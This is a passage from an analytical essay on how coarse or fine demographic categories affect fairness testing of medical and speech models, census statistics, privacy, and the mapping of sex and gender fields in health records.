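Some of this variation doesn't come from flaws in the models. One of the summary measures rises automatically when an outcome is more common, and Pfohl and colleagues' warning about unequal error rates applies to fine groups as much as to coarse ones. The variation also depends on how the coarse groups are defined. Movva and colleagues followed census guidance in classing Brazilians as White, which some people dispute, and moving them would change the variation within two of the four groups. Data from a single hospital also can't establish how well a score works for Brazilians in general. Still, the result is strong evidence that a coarse comparison can miss the largest differences.

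### Heart-risk scores in California

Two more recent studies split the same broad categories for a different purpose. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, checked the equations against the records of 361,778 primary-care patients in Northern California. One of their measures, the calibration slope, compares predicted with observed risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means fewer people fell ill than the equations predicted.

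| Group | Patients | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 81,424 | 0.84 |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 0.73 |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 4,174 | 0.85 |
| All Hispanic | 40,897 | 1.02 |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 1.01 |
| Other Hispanic | 20,508 | 1.04 |

The equations were almost exactly right for Asian Indian patients but considerably overestimated the risk of Chinese patients. The merged Asian figure shows moderate overestimation, which describes neither subgroup, even though the two are nearly the same size and neither is a small minority. The broad category seems to have hidden much less for Hispanic patients, but this is hard to judge because half of them are in a residual "other" group.

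Yan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the equations predict accurately across these populations. They also measured how well the equations rank people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equations scored between 0.79 and 0.85 in every Asian subgroup. Their conclusion is reasonable if the equations are used to decide whom to examine first, which only requires ranking. But a doctor who prescribes drugs above a fixed level of risk needs the predicted risk itself to be accurate, and would overtreat some Chinese patients by relying on these equations.

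Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 adults in Southern California for up to ten years in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*. They too found that the equations performed well overall but that performance varied among Asian subgroups. Their data also show how combining Asian people with Pacific Islanders, as researchers often do, can hide risk. The annual rate of cardiovascular disease, adjusted for age and sex, was 3.73 per 1,000 among Asian adults, 5.22 among White adults and 5.97 among Pacific Islanders. Because Pacific Islanders made up only 6.5% of the Asian and Pacific Islander total, a combined category would have had a rate of roughly 3.9, well below the White rate, despite including the group at highest risk.

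### Labels for testing and labels for training

Broad labels can hide an existing gap during testing and also prevent a method from closing it during training. Many fairness methods adjust a model group by group, for example by lowering the threshold score for flagging patients in any group with a low detection rate. If the merged group and the comparison group both have a rate of 86%, such a method will change nothing. If the comparison group's rate is 92%, the method will lower the threshold for all the merged patients, including a subgroup whose rate was already 90%. It cannot help the smaller subgroup separately unless the labels identify that subgroup.

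Giving a model the label does not guarantee improvement, however. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares an admission model with and without race as an input. Both versions had an overall accuracy of 76.75%. With race included, the share of admitted patients whom the model identified fell in the groups for which it was already weakest, from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients.

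Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested the effect of finer training labels. They used 2018 US Census Bureau records for California and two prediction tasks, one about income and the other about whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The data included White people, Black people and every Asian or Pacific Islander group with at least 300 members and enough positive and negative cases. The Asian and Pacific Islander people had a single label in one condition, two in another ("Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander"), and more than ten in the last, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian.

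Under each condition, the researchers ran an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to improve fairness. They tested every algorithm on the ten or more finest groups, regardless of the labels it had received in training. For each group, they calculated a true positive rate, here the average probability of "yes" that the model gave to people whose correct answer was "yes". They then recorded the difference between the highest and lowest rates. A smaller difference was better.

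Although the last condition used the same groups as the test, only some algorithms had the smallest difference with these finest labels. Others did better with coarser ones, and the pattern changed between tasks. The best result on travel time, a difference of 0.03 ± 0.01, came from a method trained with only two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, learning chance features of the few examples available, or that some groups are similar enough that pooling their data helps.

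In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a model on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and tested it on Black women. For income, it hardly mattered whose data they used. The model scored 75 out of 100 when trained on Black women and 76 when trained on white men, a difference within the margin of error. For travel time, the scores were 67 and 59. Merging these groups under one training label would probably do little harm in the income task but could do a good deal of harm in the travel time task.

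Results for residual categories were also mixed. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 census in which 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic, so the category was less varied than its name suggests. Treating "Other" as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment. For income, some algorithms did better when the researchers reassigned each person in "Other" to the racial group of the person with the most similar data. Wang and colleagues urge great caution with any such reassignment.

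They advise choosing training labels by combining knowledge of the groups with experiment, but testing on the finest groups available, with error bars. The advice on testing follows from the averaging argument, regardless of which algorithm performed best. But it requires enough people in each group. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the error bars for one accuracy measure spanned 21 percentage points for white patients and between 67 and 100 points for the other groups.

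### When two partitions conflict

A curator who cares about both broad and narrow groups can equalise detection rates for both by equalising them across the narrow groups. For example, if a test finds 86% of cases among South Asian, East Asian and White patients alike, it also finds 86% among Asian patients as a whole. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, prove that the same approach can fail in a different kind of task.

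The task is reconstructing a sharp picture from a blurred one. One such program, PULSE, became notorious when it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Let x* be the original picture, y the blurred version and x̂ the reconstruction. A standard that Jalal and colleagues call representation demographic parity requires that

Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ)

be the same for every group cᵢ. A picture of an Asian person should come out Asian as often as a picture of a White person comes out White.

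Suppose 80% of South Asian faces come out as South Asian, 10% as East Asian and 10% as White. Suppose also that 80% of East Asian faces come out as East Asian, 10% as South Asian and 10% as White, and that 80% of White faces come out as White. Parity holds across the three groups because each has a success rate of 80%. If we merge the two Asian groups, a South Asian face that comes out as East Asian no longer counts as a mistake, nor does an East Asian face that comes out as South Asian. The success rate for Asian faces rises to 90% while the White rate stays at 80%, so parity fails. Raising the White rate to 90% would restore parity between the two broad groups but break it among the three narrow ones.

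The general proof needs only one more step. Let α be the share of South Asians among Asians, q₁₂ the probability that a South Asian face comes out East Asian, and q₂₁ the probability of the opposite mistake. If all three narrow groups have the same success rate q, the success rate for Asians as a whole is

q + αq₁₂ + (1 − α)q₂₁.

Parity between the broad groups requires this to equal q as well, so the two added terms must sum to zero. Neither term can be negative, and both subgroups have members, so q₁₂ and q₂₁ must both be zero. This means the algorithm must never turn a member of one subgroup into a member of the other.

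This is practically impossible when blurred pictures could belong to either subgroup. An algorithm could technically comply by reconstructing every ambiguous Asian face as White and then spoiling an equal share of White faces, but nobody would want that. A companion theorem shows that only perfect reconstruction can achieve parity under every possible grouping. Any mistake replaces one picture with another, and some grouping always puts those two pictures in different subgroups of the same larger group.

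Jalal and colleagues offer another standard that avoids the conflict, conditional proportional representation. It requires, for every blurred picture y and every group, that

Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ | y).

If 50% of the people who could have produced a given blurred photo are South Asian, 30% are East Asian and 20% are White, then the reconstructions of that photo should have the same proportions. This standard still holds if the two Asian groups are merged, because the merged group makes up 80% of both the possible originals and the reconstructions. An algorithm can meet the standard without using any information about the groups, by drawing each reconstruction at random from the possible originals, weighted by how likely they are. No other method meets it for every grouping.

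This standard leaves the minority group with a higher error rate, as a test on animal pictures shows. Jalal and colleagues trained both methods on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then gave them blurred pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE got the species wrong for 101 cats and 10 dogs, while random drawing got it wrong for 70 cats and 59 dogs. The two error counts for random drawing are similar, as the theory predicts, but they amount to 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that this disparity will always occur with two groups when one is a minority. Reweighting the groups can equalise the rates, but then somebody has to choose the groups again.

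The theorem does not apply directly to diagnosis, where detecting a case is a success whatever category the patient belongs to. Jalal and colleagues leave open whether their alternative has a counterpart in diagnosis. Drawing at random from the plausible answers is tolerable for a picture that a user can generate again, but it would make little sense for telling patients whether they have diabetes.

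### Equal for which groups

Diagnosis has a simpler version of the same limit. If the patients with a disease are divided into those a test detected and those it missed, the detection rates are 100% and 0%. Only a perfect test, or one that never detects anything, has equal rates under every partition. Requiring such equality would rule out every useful but imperfect test, so people have to decide which partitions matter. Ethnicity and sex are the usual choices, but there are others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups on which a medical model performed poorly. Among men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of cases, although its accuracy for them was 89%. In another group, characterized by medical support devices and the need for an interpreter, it detected 37%. Even a very detailed ethnicity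 column might not have revealed either group.

A finding that a model is fair therefore applies only to the categories tested, and the same model can be unfair across finer ones. This does not show that coarse categories are always unjust. The Hispanic category hid little in Yan and colleagues' data, and one of Wang and colleagues' algorithms worked better with two labels than with ten. Whether merging people into one category also wrongs them, regardless of any prediction, is the separate moral question discussed above.

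Suppose that a dataset's sex column has only two values, and that one in 200 of the patients with a disease who are recorded as "Male" is non-binary, like patient 6. If a model missed every one of these non-binary patients, the detection rate for "Male" would fall by less than half a percentage point, and a comparison of men with women would barely change.

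## What finer categories cost

Giving non-binary patients their own category would let a hospital check for such a failure. But the result would depend on very few people, some of whom might have ticked the box by mistake, and publishing it could reveal who they are. Asking everyone else the question would also cost money.

### Too few people to measure

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients and 0.5% of them, or 250, are non-binary. If 4% of these 250 have a certain disease, there are 10 cases. If a model finds 8 of them, its sensitivity (true positive rate) for this group is 80%.

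The standard error tells us how much such a figure would typically vary by chance. For a proportion p among n people it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10) ≈ 0.126, or nearly 13 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 55% to 105%, though sensitivity can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 49% to 94%. The hospital therefore can't tell whether the model misses half of the non-binary patients who have the disease or about one in twenty. Among the other 49,750 patients there would be 1,990 cases, enough to estimate the same 80% sensitivity to within 2 points either way.

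The n in the formula is 10, the number of cases, not the 250 patients. The estimate of the false positive rate is more precise because it uses the 240 non-binary patients without the disease. If the model wrongly flags 10% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. So a category that is large enough for one measure can be far too small for another.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. To know the sensitivity to within 5 points, the hospital would need about 246 cases. That means 6,150 non-binary patients and 1.23 million patients in all, which a national health service has but a single hospital doesn't.

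Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, do a similar calculation for software that transcribes speech. The usual measure there is the word error rate, which counts the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds. Let δ be the difference between two groups that a researcher wants to be able to detect, and σ the standard deviation of the error rate from speaker to speaker. Each group then needs at least

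n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

speakers, where z_α and z_β depend on how sure the researcher wants to be of avoiding a false alarm and of catching a real difference. For 95% confidence, an 80% chance of detection, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, Herron and colleagues arrive at about 35 speakers per group. (That figure fits a two-sided test. The one-sided test they describe needs about 28.) Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. Recording each speaker for longer helps only a little, because the speakers still differ from one another, so a dataset with hours of speech from six people is still a sample of six.

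### Crossing several attributes

Groups shrink much faster when researchers combine attributes. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, imagine a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. The hospital's 50,000 patients would average about 20 people and less than one case of the disease per combination. Real populations are uneven, so a few combinations would have thousands of people and many would have none. The 250 non-binary patients could appear in at most a tenth of the combinations.

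A fairness method that equalises false negative rates across all these cells must satisfy more than a thousand constraints. Wu and colleagues warn that this can make a model much worse or leave no solution. They also find no clear point to stop subdividing, and no good moral reason to ignore the combinations altogether.

Ignoring combinations of attributes can also make statistics misleading. In Fair-speech, a dataset built for testing speech recognition, men had twice the word error rate of women. Its creators explained this by citing earlier findings that such software works worse for men. But as Herron and colleagues point out, the men in the dataset were also far more likely to be African American, so at least part of the gap may have had more to do with race than sex. Separating the two effects would require comparing men and women within each racial group. Herron and colleagues therefore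 favour the finest analysis that the number of speakers allows, while acknowledging the tension between using finer groups and having enough speakers in each.

### A few wrong ticks

A larger sample reduces chance variation but not the error rate from people ticking the wrong box. Suppose that 0.5% of a population belong to a group and all of them say so, while 0.3% of everyone else tick the group's box by mistake. Out of 100,000 people, 500 tick it correctly and about 299 wrongly, so about 37% of the people counted in the group don't belong to it. The share would be the same with a million people.

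In general, if a share π of the population belongs to the group and a share f of the rest tick the box by mistake, the proportion of wrong entries is

(1 − π)f / (π + (1 − π)f).

An error rate that can make a small category's data unusable hardly matters when π, the category's share of the population, is large. If half of a population are women and 0.3% of the men tick "Female", only about 0.3% of the recorded women are men.

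Wrong entries also blur real differences between groups, as they did for the North Carolina voters whose race a tool had guessed. If 10% of the true members have some condition, compared with 4% of everyone else, the recorded group will show a rate of about 7.8%, assuming that people who ticked the box by mistake have the condition at the 4% rate.

### The 2021 census of England and Wales

In 2021, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) added a voluntary question on gender identity to the census of England and Wales. It asked people aged 16 and over whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. Those who ticked "No" could write in their identity. About 262,000 people, or 0.54%, ticked "No". ONS counted all of them as trans, a term that here includes non-binary people.

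The results soon looked odd, with the highest shares of people counted as trans in the London boroughs of Newham and Brent. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) reports that people whose main language was not English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10% of adults but 29% of those counted as trans. Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, argued that some people had misunderstood the question.

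Scotland's census a year later supplied a comparison. It asked people whether they considered themselves trans or had a trans history, defined the term on the form, and gave "non-binary, trans man, trans woman" as examples of what to write. ONS (2025) set the two countries' results side by side:

| Main language and level of English | Counted as trans, England and Wales | Counted as trans, Scotland | Uncertain answers among those counted in England and Wales |
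|---|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh, in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% | 60% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% | 87% |
| Another language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% | 90% |

The last column comes from a review of what people had written. Of those who ticked "No", 32% gave an answer that clearly indicated a trans identity, 45% left the box blank, and 23% wrote something that matched their answer to the sex question, such as "man" from someone who had ticked "Male". ONS treats the last two groups, 68% of the total, as uncertain. It expects that some of these people are trans. For example, a trans man who ticked "Male" and wrote "man" would be in the uncertain group. Even if every uncertain answer was a mistake, fewer than 4 adults in 1,000 made one, which would be a very good result for most questions.

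In the census for England and Wales, trans people appeared more likely than others to have no qualifications, while in Scotland's census they appeared less likely. ONS now advises against using the English and Welsh figures on qualifications. It also says that nobody should use the census to estimate the numbers of trans men, trans women or non-binary people. Only 0.06% of adults in England and Wales were counted as non-binary, against 0.20% in Scotland, where the form named that identity. So the question used in England and Wales probably counted some people as trans who weren't, and missed many non-binary people who would have said so if prompted.

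Some findings still held when ONS recalculated its results assuming that anywhere from none to all of the uncertain answers were wrong. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who are trans ranges from 1.00% down to 0.63% under these assumptions, but younger people remain more likely to be trans than older people. Trans people also still report worse health and are more likely to rent their homes.

The regulator, OSR, concluded that the question "did not work as intended". At ONS's request, it removed the statistics' accreditation and reclassified them as "official statistics in development". OSR still considered a national figure of about 1 in 200 plausible, partly because Scotland's figure is close, at 0.44%. It criticised ONS for defending its numbers too long, but found no evidence for the claim that interest groups had captured ONS.

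ONS had taken care beforehand. When the criticism began, it explained that it had translated the questionnaire into nearly 50 languages, and that people in its tests had understood the wording it chose better than a direct question about being transgender. A rehearsal in 2019 involved about 300,000 households, and OSR notes that some participants found the question difficult. But an error that affects a few people in a thousand, most of them in one part of the population, is hard to find in advance. Interviews with a few dozen people will probably miss it, and a rehearsal will reveal it only if somebody checks the answers for the right pattern.

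Australia changed its design for its August 2026 census, which included an optional question on gender for people aged 16 and over (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census*). The options were "man", "woman", "nonbinary", "prefer not to answer" and a space for another term. Naming the options should at least reduce the number of blank answers, if Scotland is a guide. In Scotland, 16% of those counted as trans gave no specific identity, compared with 45% in England and Wales.

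### Small numbers and privacy

Rare categories also make people easier to recognise. Suppose a clinic publishes an anonymous table of diagnoses by age band and gender, and it shows one non-binary patient in their twenties, who has depression. Anyone who knows a non-binary person of that age who goes to the clinic can learn their diagnosis from the table. Statisticians call this re-identification. The danger is greater when a researcher releases individual records, because someone can match the age, postcode and gender in a record against another list that includes names. A gender category with 250 people in it narrows that search far more than one with 25,000.

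The standard defence is small-cell suppression, in which the publisher leaves out any count below a set number, often 5 or 10. Blanking that one cell is usually not enough. If a table shows 40 patients in total, 21 women and 17 men, a reader can work out that the blank cell contains 2. The publisher must then also hide the total or one of the other counts, so protecting a small group also removes some information about larger ones. Finer categories lead to more hidden counts, including those for the people the new category was meant to make visible.

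Publishers can also merge small groups. OSR notes that 0.33% of people in the 2021 Canadian census gave different answers to the questions about sex and gender. Statistics Canada shows non-binary people separately in national tables. In tables for small areas, it distributes them between two broad groups, "Men+" and "Women+", where the plus sign shows that the group includes some non-binary people. Collecting fine categories but reporting coarse ones protects people from being identified by their neighbours and keeps them in the local totals. But a town council can't learn from these tables how many non-binary residents it has, and people who declined to call themselves men or women are still placed in one of the two groups.

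Neither method protects anyone from the people who hold the full records. *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance* (León-Giraldo, Salamanca and Quevedo, 2026) describes this as part of a larger problem in which trans people can be missing from official statistics and overexposed elsewhere. A state or hospital may collect information for care, identification or benefits, then link it to other databases or reuse it for surveillance. The paper cites a study in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam in which about three-quarters of focus group participants described abuse involving technology. That study is good evidence of why people might hesitate to tick a box, but less so of how often medical records are misused.

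León-Giraldo and colleagues are at least as worried by the loss of data already being collected, and they do not conclude that governments should stop asking. Between January 2025 and January 2026, about 360 US federal data collections dropped at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity, and officials processed 83% of these removals as "non-substantive" changes. In Colombia, death certificates have never recorded trans identities, so nobody can use them to count trans people's deaths or study the causes. León-Giraldo and colleagues would decide case by case, asking whether a legitimate health or public purpose needs the information, whether the categories are accurate, whether the communities concerned helped to design them, whether collection leads to resources or accountability, and whether the data are safe from harmful uses.

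### A box that nobody ticks

A curator can offer a finer category and still end up with nobody in it. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* examined six collections of English recordings that researchers use, or might use, to test whether speech software works equally well for everyone. The largest, Common Voice, is open to anyone and lets contributors describe themselves as male, female, non-binary or transgender. Among its 94,911 speakers, the audit found none who had chosen non-binary or transgender. If the speakers resembled the British population, more than 400 of them would be in those two categories.

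Fair-speech had some non-binary participants, but its creators left them out of the published dataset because there were too few recordings and they did not want to "show skewed results". The reason is respectable, but users of the dataset can't tell whether a group was removed or never took part. Only two of the six datasets contained anyone outside the two usual categories. One had about 80 such speakers out of 5,567, who were paid to take part, and the other had one out of 122.

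*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* suggests that people avoid identifying themselves openly because doing so exposes them to discrimination and surveillance, especially in recordings, since voices are hard to anonymise. Common Voice's fixed list may also have discouraged some people. The audit can't show how many such people contributed without identifying themselves and how many didn't contribute. A larger appeal of the same kind seems unlikely to reach either group.

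Two smaller collections, one with 14 speakers and the other with 20, succeeded with a different approach. After an ethics review, researchers from the queer community recruited the speakers through social media and word of mouth. Anyone who wants the 14-speaker collection must meet the lead researcher and explain how they will use it. These precautions probably helped to win the speakers' trust, but they are slow, and neither collection has the 35 speakers per group that Herron and colleagues calculated were needed.

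### When "other" is good enough

Researchers can combine groups that are too small to analyse separately. Herron and colleagues accept an "other" category for this purpose because the combined group may have enough speakers for a meaningful comparison with the larger ones, though they concede that it marginalises the identities of the people in it. They also recommend merging groups when there is no reason to expect a difference between them. For example, voices change little in middle age, so separate bands for speakers in their forties and fifties would split the sample without any benefit.

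An "other" category can reveal a problem. An earlier study of Common Voice, which the audit describes, compared speakers listed as male, female and "other". Some speech models did better for men and some for women, but every model did worse for "other". That group had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language, and we can't tell from the result which of them the software misunderstood, or why.

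In medicine, an "other" category can be nearly useless. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) describe their earlier test of a model that helped an American health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They had enough data for only three groups, white patients, Black patients and "all other races", and they say the last group had little utility because it put Asian and American Indian patients together. Grouping these patients is still better than deleting them, as long as nobody assumes that a good result for "other" holds for each group inside it.

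### What statistics can recover

Statisticians can get more out of a small group by using what they know about larger ones. The general method is partial pooling, which moves each group's own result towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group is small. In its simplest form the estimate for a group is

w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²),

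where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates from group to group. Take the model that found 8 of 10 cases, and suppose that its average sensitivity across many groups is 90% and that groups typically differ from this by 5 points. Then w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.016) ≈ 0.14, and the estimate for non-binary patients is about 89%. If the group had 1,000 cases and the same sensitivity of 80%, w would be 0.94 and the estimate just under 81%.

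Across many groups, such estimates tend to be closer to the truth than the raw figures. The 95% interval for the non-binary patients also narrows, to roughly 80% to 98%. But the extra precision comes from assuming that this group is probably much like the rest, which is the very thing a fairness test is meant to test. If the model works badly for non-binary patients, pooling will hide most of the problem until there are enough cases to outweigh the average.

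Wastvedt and colleagues developed another approach for the COVID-19 model. They start from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases).

If the model misses 20% of all cases, and a group accounts for 2% of the cases but 3% of those missed, its miss rate is 20% × 3/2 = 30%. This calculation is an improvement only if the researcher estimates the shares with statistical models instead of simply counting them. The models draw on every patient's illnesses, medicines and test results, so patients outside the group also contribute information. This requires the extra assumption that, once all those details are known, knowing a patient's group doesn't help predict the outcome. In simulations the method worked reasonably well even when the assumption was false, but it would be hard to defend for a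 group whose risk depends on something missing from the record.

The method let the researchers divide 3,649 patients into five ethnic groups instead of three. They obtained a useful estimate for Black patients even though the model had missed only 11 cases among them. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who numbered about 55, or 1.5% of the total, the older method had given a miss rate of 100% and no interval. The new method gave a more believable figure, with an interval from 0% to 100%. The researchers also had records of 8,449 other patients to help estimate group membership, but the weighting procedure gave those records a weight of only 0.004.

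Even then, much of the detail in the records went unused. Patients had given 48 different answers to the ethnicity question. The researchers grouped the 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with the Asian patients, and removed everyone who had marked "other" or more than one race.

In principle, a total can also be corrected for wrong ticks. If 0.8% of people tick a box and 0.3% of non-members are known to tick it by mistake, the true share is (0.8 − 0.3)/(100 − 0.3), or about 0.5%. But a mistake rate of 0.2% would give 0.6%, and a rate of 0.4% would give 0.4%. ONS had little evidence of the true rate in the census, so it published guidance on which conclusions were safe instead of a corrected total. A corrected total also would not have shown which individual answers were wrong. No estimator can recover the speakers whom Fair-speech left out.

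### Time and money

Finer categories require asking every patient an extra question that concerns only a few of them. If a hospital has 50,000 patients, 250 of them non-binary, and the question takes a receptionist 30 seconds, asking everyone takes about 417 hours, or 100 minutes of staff time per non-binary patient. The hospital must also change its software and train its staff, and its new records will no longer match its old ones. Curators who want better categories often say they lack the time and data for them.

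Finding a question that works adds to the cost. ONS will invite 220,000 households to a trial in March 2027 to prepare for the next census. *A chance to shape Census 2031* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the trial will produce no statistics, only lessons about how to run the census, and that part of it supports research on a new ethnicity question. ONS has not yet decided what the questionnaire will contain. For some proposed topics, it will first consider whether existing government records could meet the need. Using these records saves money, but few official records include gender identity.

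### When a finer category is worth it

These drawbacks suggest that a finer category is worth adding if somebody can name a use that the coarser one serves badly, the entries will be numerous and accurate enough for that use, and the people in the category stand to gain more from the use than they risk by being recorded. These conditions have to be checked separately for each use, because a category may meet them for one use but not another.

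In the heart-risk equations described earlier, separating Chinese from Asian Indian patients is easy to justify because both groups were large and the difference between them could change who receives drugs. A "non-binary" box at the hospital is justified if it helps a doctor treat and address one patient properly, which requires no sample, as long as patients may decline to answer and the hospital limits who can see the answer. It is not justified as a way to measure the model's sensitivity unless many hospitals pool their records.

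The rule is harder to apply to the census question. The question passed for a rough national total and failed for comparing boroughs or counting non-binary people, but nobody could have known this beforehand because it depended on an error rate that only the census revealed. Applying the rule to a new question about a small group therefore requires a trial large enough to detect mistakes at a rate of a few per thousand.

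The British government's statisticians are testing a similar rule. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked which ethnic groups should get their own tick-box on official forms, and received requests for more than 180. According to ONS's *Government Statistical Service Harmonisation* (2025), they scored the evidence that somebody needed data on each group, for example to monitor equality or allocate resources, and then checked whether existing information, such as written-in answers or country of birth, could serve instead. Seven proposals passed: Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali and Ukrainian boxes, and separate boxes for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. These still have to pass a test of public acceptability, then tests of questionnaire space, the burden on respondents, data quality and comparability with earlier years.

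The exercise shows that such a rule can be applied, and how severe it is. One weakness is that a group must supply evidence of need before anyone collects data on it. This is easier for groups with charities and councils to argue for them, and a need that nobody has measured may look like no need. The write-in box partly makes up for this. ONS will keep it for everyone, and the statisticians are reviewing what people have written there, so a group that nobody proposed in the consultation could still get its own box.

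## What a medical field called "sex" or "gender" records

Researchers who work with medical records seldom choose between coarse and fine categories. They receive a column headed "sex" or "gender" that holds an M or an F for nearly every patient. To judge whether two values are enough, they need to know what the letters stand for, which is often undocumented.

### What an "M" can stand for

Suppose that patient 5, the trans man whom the hospital first recorded as female, is now 33, takes testosterone, has had no surgery, and has changed his driving licence but not his birth certificate.

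| What the column might record | Usual source | Entry for patient 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | A look at the newborn's genitals | F |
| Legal sex | An official document | M on his licence, F on his birth certificate |
| Administrative gender | Whatever the hospital keeps for billing and identification | M or F, depending on what he showed |
| Gender identity | His own answer | M |
| Chromosomes | A genetic test, which few patients have had | Probably XX |
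| Organs | Examination, scans, surgical history | Uterus and ovaries |
| Hormones | A blood test | Testosterone in the usual male range |

For most people, all the rows give the same letter, which is why a single column works as well as it does. The rows for patient 5 give different letters, so someone who sees only an M cannot tell which row it came from.

The letter's meaning can also vary between hospitals. In *Sex Trouble*, an article on medical machine learning, Albert and Delano (2022) point out that many transgender people may have changed the sex in their records so that doctors would treat them respectfully, when records had no separate field for gender identity. Who counts as "F" at a hospital may therefore depend on the local rules for changing a name, and may change when those rules do.

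People reading a medical record usually infer a patient's chromosomes, organs and hormones from the M or F. Albert and Delano report that clinicians and researchers commonly take an M to imply a certain testosterone level, more muscle or a particular build of pelvis. Such inferences are wrong for many people who are not transgender. For example, a woman has less oestrogen after menopause, but her record still shows an F.

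People who disagree on most other questions about sex and gender data object to using one column for several facts. Sex Matters, a British campaign group that wants reliable records of biological sex, argues in *Sex and digital identities* (2022) that a single field cannot both record sex accurately and validate a person's sense of identity.

### From the registration desk to the model

The value in the column is first entered at registration. Thompson, Kronk and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection*, describe this process at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, which uses Epic, a common EHR program. Staff fill in the patient's "sex" from an insurance card or driving licence when they first open the chart. The patient and the clinicians can see the entry on the demographics screen but cannot change it there. Patient 5 hands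 over his licence and staff record an M, which at this point means legal sex.

Different record systems then store the answer in different codes. In *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records*, Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020) found 21 lists of values for sex in Canadian health records and 22 for gender. The code "U" could mean unknown, undifferentiated or undetermined. Some lists explained "other" as including "transsexual", while one used it for anyone staff could not uniquely identify.

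To send a record elsewhere, a hospital may translate it into FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data that the organisation HL7 maintains. HL7 (2023) defines administrative gender as the gender "used for administrative purposes" and allows four codes: male, female, other and unknown. Patient 5's M becomes "male". A clinic that had asked him would send the same code, so the recipient can't tell whether the value came from a licence or from the patient's own answer. In its separate guide to representing sex and gender, HL7 calls administrative gender "semantically vague". A draft of an earlier version gave "hermaphrodite" as its example of "other", which is now defined as any value apart from male, female and unknown.

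The data often goes next into a research database in the OMOP format, a common layout that lets researchers run one analysis on records from many hospitals. The research network OHDSI maintains the format. The format's sex or gender column is named "gender_concept_id", but under OHDSI's ratified convention, it should hold the patient's assigned sex at birth. Gender identity belongs in a different table, where entries are dated. Few hospitals can supply sex at birth for everybody, so *Merge pull request #718* (clairblacketer, 2025), an update to the OMOP documentation, says to use whatever gender or sex value exists "under the assumption that it is the biological sex at birth".

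Patient 5's "male" therefore becomes 8507, the OMOP number for male, which means that he was recorded as male at birth. This is false, even though everyone followed the official instructions. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to this translation, describes the FHIR code "male" as male gender identity and reserves the OMOP column for biological sex, but still maps the code into that column. Although OMOP also keeps the original code in a second column, that code is only the word "male", so it doesn't show which meaning was intended.

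If the hospital's software lets staff record Patient 6, who is non-binary, as "other", the guide translates the entry into an OMOP concept displayed as "Unknown". A patient whose gender really is unknown gets a different number with the same displayed name, and HL7 warns that software that matches by name will choose between the two arbitrarily. Answer Digital's *Person gender concept id*, a British mapping for cancer-treatment records, converts both "indeterminate" and "not known" to 0.

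OMOP's main table also holds only one value per person. UCLH, a London hospital trust, tells users of its OMOP data to expect a single gender for each patient "even though in life these data may change over time". When a patient has several values, Answer Digital's query keeps the highest code. Because 1 is male and 2 is female, a patient with one record of each is listed as female even if the male record is more recent.

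Other rules remove such patients entirely. OHDSI's *CDM Table*, which sets out how to convert an American insurance database, instructs analysts to delete any patient whose gender code changed between periods of enrolment, or whose latest code is neither M nor F. If patient 5's insurer changed his F to an M, researchers would also lose his diagnoses and prescriptions, which they can reach only through his entry in the main table.

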